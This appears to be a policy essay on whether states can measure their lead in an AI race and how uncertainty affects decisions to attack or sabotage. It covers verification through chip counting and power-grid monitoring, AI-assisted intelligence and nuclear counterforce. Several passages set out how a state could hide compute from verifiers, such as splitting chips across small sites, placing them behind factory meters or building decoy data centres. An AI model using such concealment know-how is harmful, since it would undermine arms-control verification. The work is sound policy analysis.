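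Analytic war games could test whether uncertainty about a lead restrains attack. Researchers design these games like experiments and run them many times to test a particular hypothesis, and an article in War on the Rocks distinguishes them from games for teaching or exploration. Researchers could tell every team that its best estimate of the lead was 15 months, but give half of the teams a likely range of 12 to 18 months and the other half a range of 6 to 24. If failure would be disastrous and waiting fairly safe, the worked calculation predicts fewer open attacks by the teams with the wider range. If the best estimate is instead 9 months and the teams have a cheap covert weapon, it predicts more sabotage by those with the wider range.

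Six games would be far too few. Suppose three of six teams would attack regardless of the intelligence they received. If researchers randomly divided the teams into two groups of three, all three attackers would end up in the same group one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in attacks from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 independent games in each group.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Friedman and colleagues, who gave national security professionals probabilities as numbers or words. But their experiments varied how uncertainty was expressed, not the amount of it, and were not about AI.

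## Whether advanced AI would make a lead easier to measure

In a war game, the designers decide how precisely the players know their lead. A real government depends on estimates from its intelligence agencies. Advanced AI could help analysts find a rival's hidden data centres, but it could also help the rival hide them, and it could speed up progress so much that estimates go out of date within weeks.

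### The argument for a fast and visible race

Sarah Kreps, in the book by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the main danger is uncertainty and that AGI could reduce it. The argument has six steps:

1. A state that cannot tell what a rival's new technology is for, or how far it has got, assumes the worst and builds up its own forces.
2. The rival reacts the same way, until each fears facing a stronger opponent later and may find it rational to strike first.
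3. AI makes this problem worse than nuclear weapons did, because nobody can count it from outside.
4. The most dangerous time is therefore the period before AGI, when states are deeply unsure of one another's abilities and intentions.
5. If states pass through this period quickly, and can see one another's progress, they will form similar expectations.
6. Once AGI exists, governments can use it to predict how a crisis would unfold, such as how a rival would interpret a blockade, and so make fewer mistakes.

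Kreps imagines governments and companies running separate forecasting systems that share some assumptions, so that rivals would at least agree on what a particular move was likely to cause.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were very unsure of each other. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in any of them, and the satellite photographs that reduced its uncertainty in 1961 probably made a small first strike easier to plan.

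AGI's predictions would also arrive only after the period that Kreps considers most dangerous. And better prediction may not bring restraint. In Fearon's bargaining model, a leader that knew how much war would harm its rival would demand everything the rival was willing to concede. That would avoid a war by making coercion more effective. A leader would also have one less reason to refrain from sabotage if its AI predicted no retaliation.

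Kreps assumes a "moderate level of transparency", in which governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of ability, but not the code or the training data. This is roughly true of public models today, which is why outsiders can estimate the gap between them, but much less true of unreleased ones. Kreps recognises that states revealing their progress may lose out to those hiding it, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. The book's editors ask whether competition would make transparency less likely, even after AGI.

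Visible progress could also provoke the attack that Kreps wants to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. If that is right, a state that could clearly see a rival pulling ahead would be more likely to sabotage it than a state that was unsure.

### Counting computers

Outsiders have the best chance of measuring AI's computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched just 15% of the chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that even a complete analysis of a data centre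 may not reveal who uses it, because some rental deals are secret.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| H100s | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Large plant, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Units like those on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate |
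| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

Some researchers conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. If a state is trying to hide its sites, nobody can rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Investigators could also look for unusual electricity use. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100 chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips run day and night, while most businesses close, so a site with its own meter stands out. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers once stole power at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 chips. The electricity company compared readings from different parts of the grid and cut the theft by more than 80%.

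An AI developer could get around this by putting the chips behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Inspectors would then have to visit in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make roughly as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors do now, about 30,000 a year.

Parshall estimates that a secret project would need about 20,000 H100s to train a model with 10^27 calculations in two years. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training, and all four would ban training runs that use more calculations than this. If the project split its chips into groups of 16, it would need at least 1,250 sites. If it kept them together, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States would use enough power to conceal them. If the million unaccounted-for chips were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for about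 fifty such projects.

Some of these methods need more cooperation from the rival than others. A satellite can photograph Chinese buildings without permission, but an American agency could read Chinese electricity meters only by agreement or by hacking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes cameras inside data centres and checks for hidden rooms, which would also require access. Verification could therefore maintain the transparency that Kreps assumes if both states agreed to it, but a leader would learn much less about a rival that refused.

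Even a complete count of chips would not show what a rival was doing with them. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could split a large training run among several innocent-looking data centres, or blur the difference between training a model and running one.

### Progress that leaves little trace

A rival could also gain ground through better software, which is harder to detect than new data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

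Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, and many promising ideas fail that test. A leader might therefore notice a breakthrough when its rival began large trials, but by then the rival could have been working on it for months.

Many of the 28 verification methods that Scher lists depend on people. Agencies could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers or recruit spies. Probably tens of thousands of people can advance the best AI, so searching among them is manageable. The search would become harder if AI did most of the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than scientists, and fewer people would know enough to reveal the work.

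Automated research could also make the lead change faster, as in the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues. An estimate that was right when an analyst wrote it could be badly wrong by the time the president read it. Automating research would also deprive a leader of human sources just when it most needed fresh information.

A leader may not know what its own models can do. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model fails many tasks when it reasons briefly but can do them when it uses more computing power to think. A government that tests its own model with little computing power and one stolen from a rival with much more could misjudge which side is ahead.

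### What AI adds to intelligence work

AI already helps with military intelligence. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This shows that commanders find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how often the tools were right. Similar systems could search satellite images, intercepted messages and purchase records for signs of a secret AI project.

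Cyber espionage could resolve more of the doubt, because a government that stole a rival's unreleased model could test it directly. Miles Brundage thinks leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their secrets. AI may make such theft harder, however. RAND researchers expect it to help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws for spies to exploit.

Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but this accuracy may not carry over to war. Forecasters can check predictions about elections or prices against thousands of results, while James Fearon notes that there is no such record for the military events that matter here. A government would find it very hard to know whether an AI's forecasts of such events were better than its own or highly misleading.

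### Finding against hiding

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can reliably lift the "fog of war". Lin explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book.

One problem is that data may be false, so analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore. They cannot get this theory from the data alone, because any evidence for it may be false too.

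Combining data can also require an impossible amount of computing. Suppose analysts are watching 30 vehicles, each of which could be a missile launcher or a decoy. That allows more than a billion combinations, and ten more vehicles would raise the number to over a trillion. With a clear report on each vehicle, analysts could identify them one at a time. But if a report might refer to several vehicles, or might be fake, they have to consider whole combinations, and the work can grow faster than their computing power.

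Lin notes that this result describes the worst case. The problem may be easier on real battlefields, and an approximate answer often takes far less work. But an enemy that is hiding will try to make the problem hard. A president can learn a great deal from a rough estimate of the lead, such as that a rival's AI is five to seven months behind, but finding nearly all of the rival's submarines does not make a disarming strike safe. Geist's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an attack would succeed than to doubt an estimate of the lead.

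Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, also expect uncertainty in war to remain and perhaps grow. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. Armies have usually depended on a few talented people for deception on this scale, but AI could do it continuously. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report is not independent support for his book.

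A rival could adapt these methods to its AI programme by building empty data centres, leaking invented test results, or having its researchers exchange misleading messages. Militaries already compete to degrade each other's data analysis, according to NDU Press (2026). A leader that relied heavily on AI analysts should therefore expect its rival to target them.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

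Fearon explains why a leader could know the size of its lead and still not know whether an attack would work. Before nuclear weapons, relative size and strength mattered most in a war between great powers. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

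The leader could escape this kind of contest only with an almost perfect defence or a strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear forces at once. Thousands of things would have to go right in such a strike, and nobody can practise it on the real target. An air traffic system is also complex, but its operators can keep testing and correcting it. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

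Suppose a strike has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the strike has a 90% chance of success, well above the 75% that an open attack needed in the worked calculation. If each works 99.9% of the time, the chance is only 37%. Planners would need thousands of realistic trials of each step to tell these cases apart, and the trials could not include countermeasures they didn't know about. They could assign extra weapons in case some broke down, but these would not help against a submarine they had failed to find.

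A defender can also be unpredictable on purpose. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice from the general's past behaviour. The defender can also hide weapons near the attacker's cities in advance, or separate its nuclear computers more strictly from outside networks.

Fearon admits one possible exception. A state whose AI could remove every hostile intrusion from its own systems while disabling its opponent's communications might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

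A leader cannot rehearse a cyberattack on a rival's actual data centre, but it may not need to if a failed attack would do it little harm.

### The case that AI could find the weapons

Some analysts expect AI to expose the forces that Geist and Fearon think will stay hidden. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, who warns that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Lin also quotes James Johnson, who thinks AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear weapons faster and cheaper.

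Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considered this possibility in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. Winter-Levy thought AI was well suited to finding missile launchers on trucks, because the United States probably already has more data about them than its analysts can process. Submarines are harder to find because the oceans are enormous, radar barely works underwater, and modern submarines are very quiet. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could make a preemptive attack a disaster.

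*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, is more optimistic about a first strike. In peacetime most nuclear weapons are at known bases, so an attacker that achieved surprise would have to search for only a few submarines. AI might also make missile defence cheap enough to stop whatever survived, which partly answers the objection that the strike itself must be perfect. However, the attacker would then be relying on an unrehearsed strike and a defence it had never tested against a real nuclear attack.

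pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to develop these abilities after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A rival only six months behind would reach the same level of AI well before then and could use it to protect its forces. The plan would therefore work only if the lead was much longer or was growing, and a leader that doubted this would have good reason to doubt the plan. pimpale expects the leader's better AI to let it overcome countermeasures faster than the rival could invent them. Geist thinks the defender has the advantage, because it knows its own forces and can test ways of hiding them, while the attacker has to guess.

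Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, so that one decade would bring a century of progress. Navies plan their submarines decades ahead and could not redesign them at that pace. But Lalwani notes that other defences are simple, such as putting nets over roads or building fake launchers, and a state can use them without having advanced AI.

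### Who gets the clearer picture

If both sides learn how far apart they are, they are less likely to both expect to win, which gives them less reason to fight. A rival that knows it cannot hide a crash programme may also decide not to start one, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Kreps hopes for both benefits. But when a small lead is decisive, states that know they are close have more reason to rush. And if both can see that the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the rival may attack while it can, or the leader may strike first because it expects that attack. Shared knowledge should restrain the leader most when its lead is comfortable but not about to become overwhelming.

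A leader might instead be the only one to learn how large its lead is. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if American AI became much better at analysing data the country already had. The rival would then have no reason to improve its defences, and an attack by the leader could for a time be unusually likely to succeed.

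The leader could not use this secret in an ultimatum without revealing much of it. pimpale writes that a public advantage might make the rival give in without a fight but would also allow it time to prepare, while a secret advantage would be useful only in an actual attack. Knowledge that only the leader has therefore makes a surprise attack more attractive compared with a threat.

Secrecy can also prevent better intelligence from making an attack less likely. In Jelnov and colleagues' example, the chance of attack fell from 73% to about 9% when the accuracy of the attacker's intelligence rose from 80% to 95%, because the rival knew about the improvement and mostly stopped building bombs. If the improvement were secret, the rival would keep building as before, and by the same formulas the chance of attack would still be 71%. Only about 1% of attacks would fall on a state without a bomb, down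 from 11%. A leader that wants better intelligence to deter its rival therefore has to let the rival know about it.

One-sided knowledge may still calm a leader that has been overestimating its rival. If the leader learned privately that the rival was two years behind, it could spend more time on safety and would have less reason to consider sabotage. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, even a leader that discovered its rival was close could be more careful, as long as the rival didn't know.

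AI could also make a leader more confident without making its judgments more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay published in May 2026, describes early "hype periods" in which people overestimate a technology and so become less likely to look for its errors. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack.

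Suppose an AI system estimates that an open attack has a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. With the payoffs in the worked calculation, a leader who trusts the estimate expects to gain 60 points by attacking but would lose 60 on average. A leader could also trust a system too little. The essay predicts "trust gaps" later on, when a system works better than people believe. A president who treated a true 90% as 60% would hold back. Lalwani suspects that a president might similarly doubt an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

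A rival's deception can also give the leader false confidence, but this usually prevents an attack, because the rival bluffs to look either harmless or too strong to attack. It has no reason to persuade the leader that an attack is both necessary and easy. The leader is more likely to get that idea from its own analysts or from a company selling it a system for finding targets.
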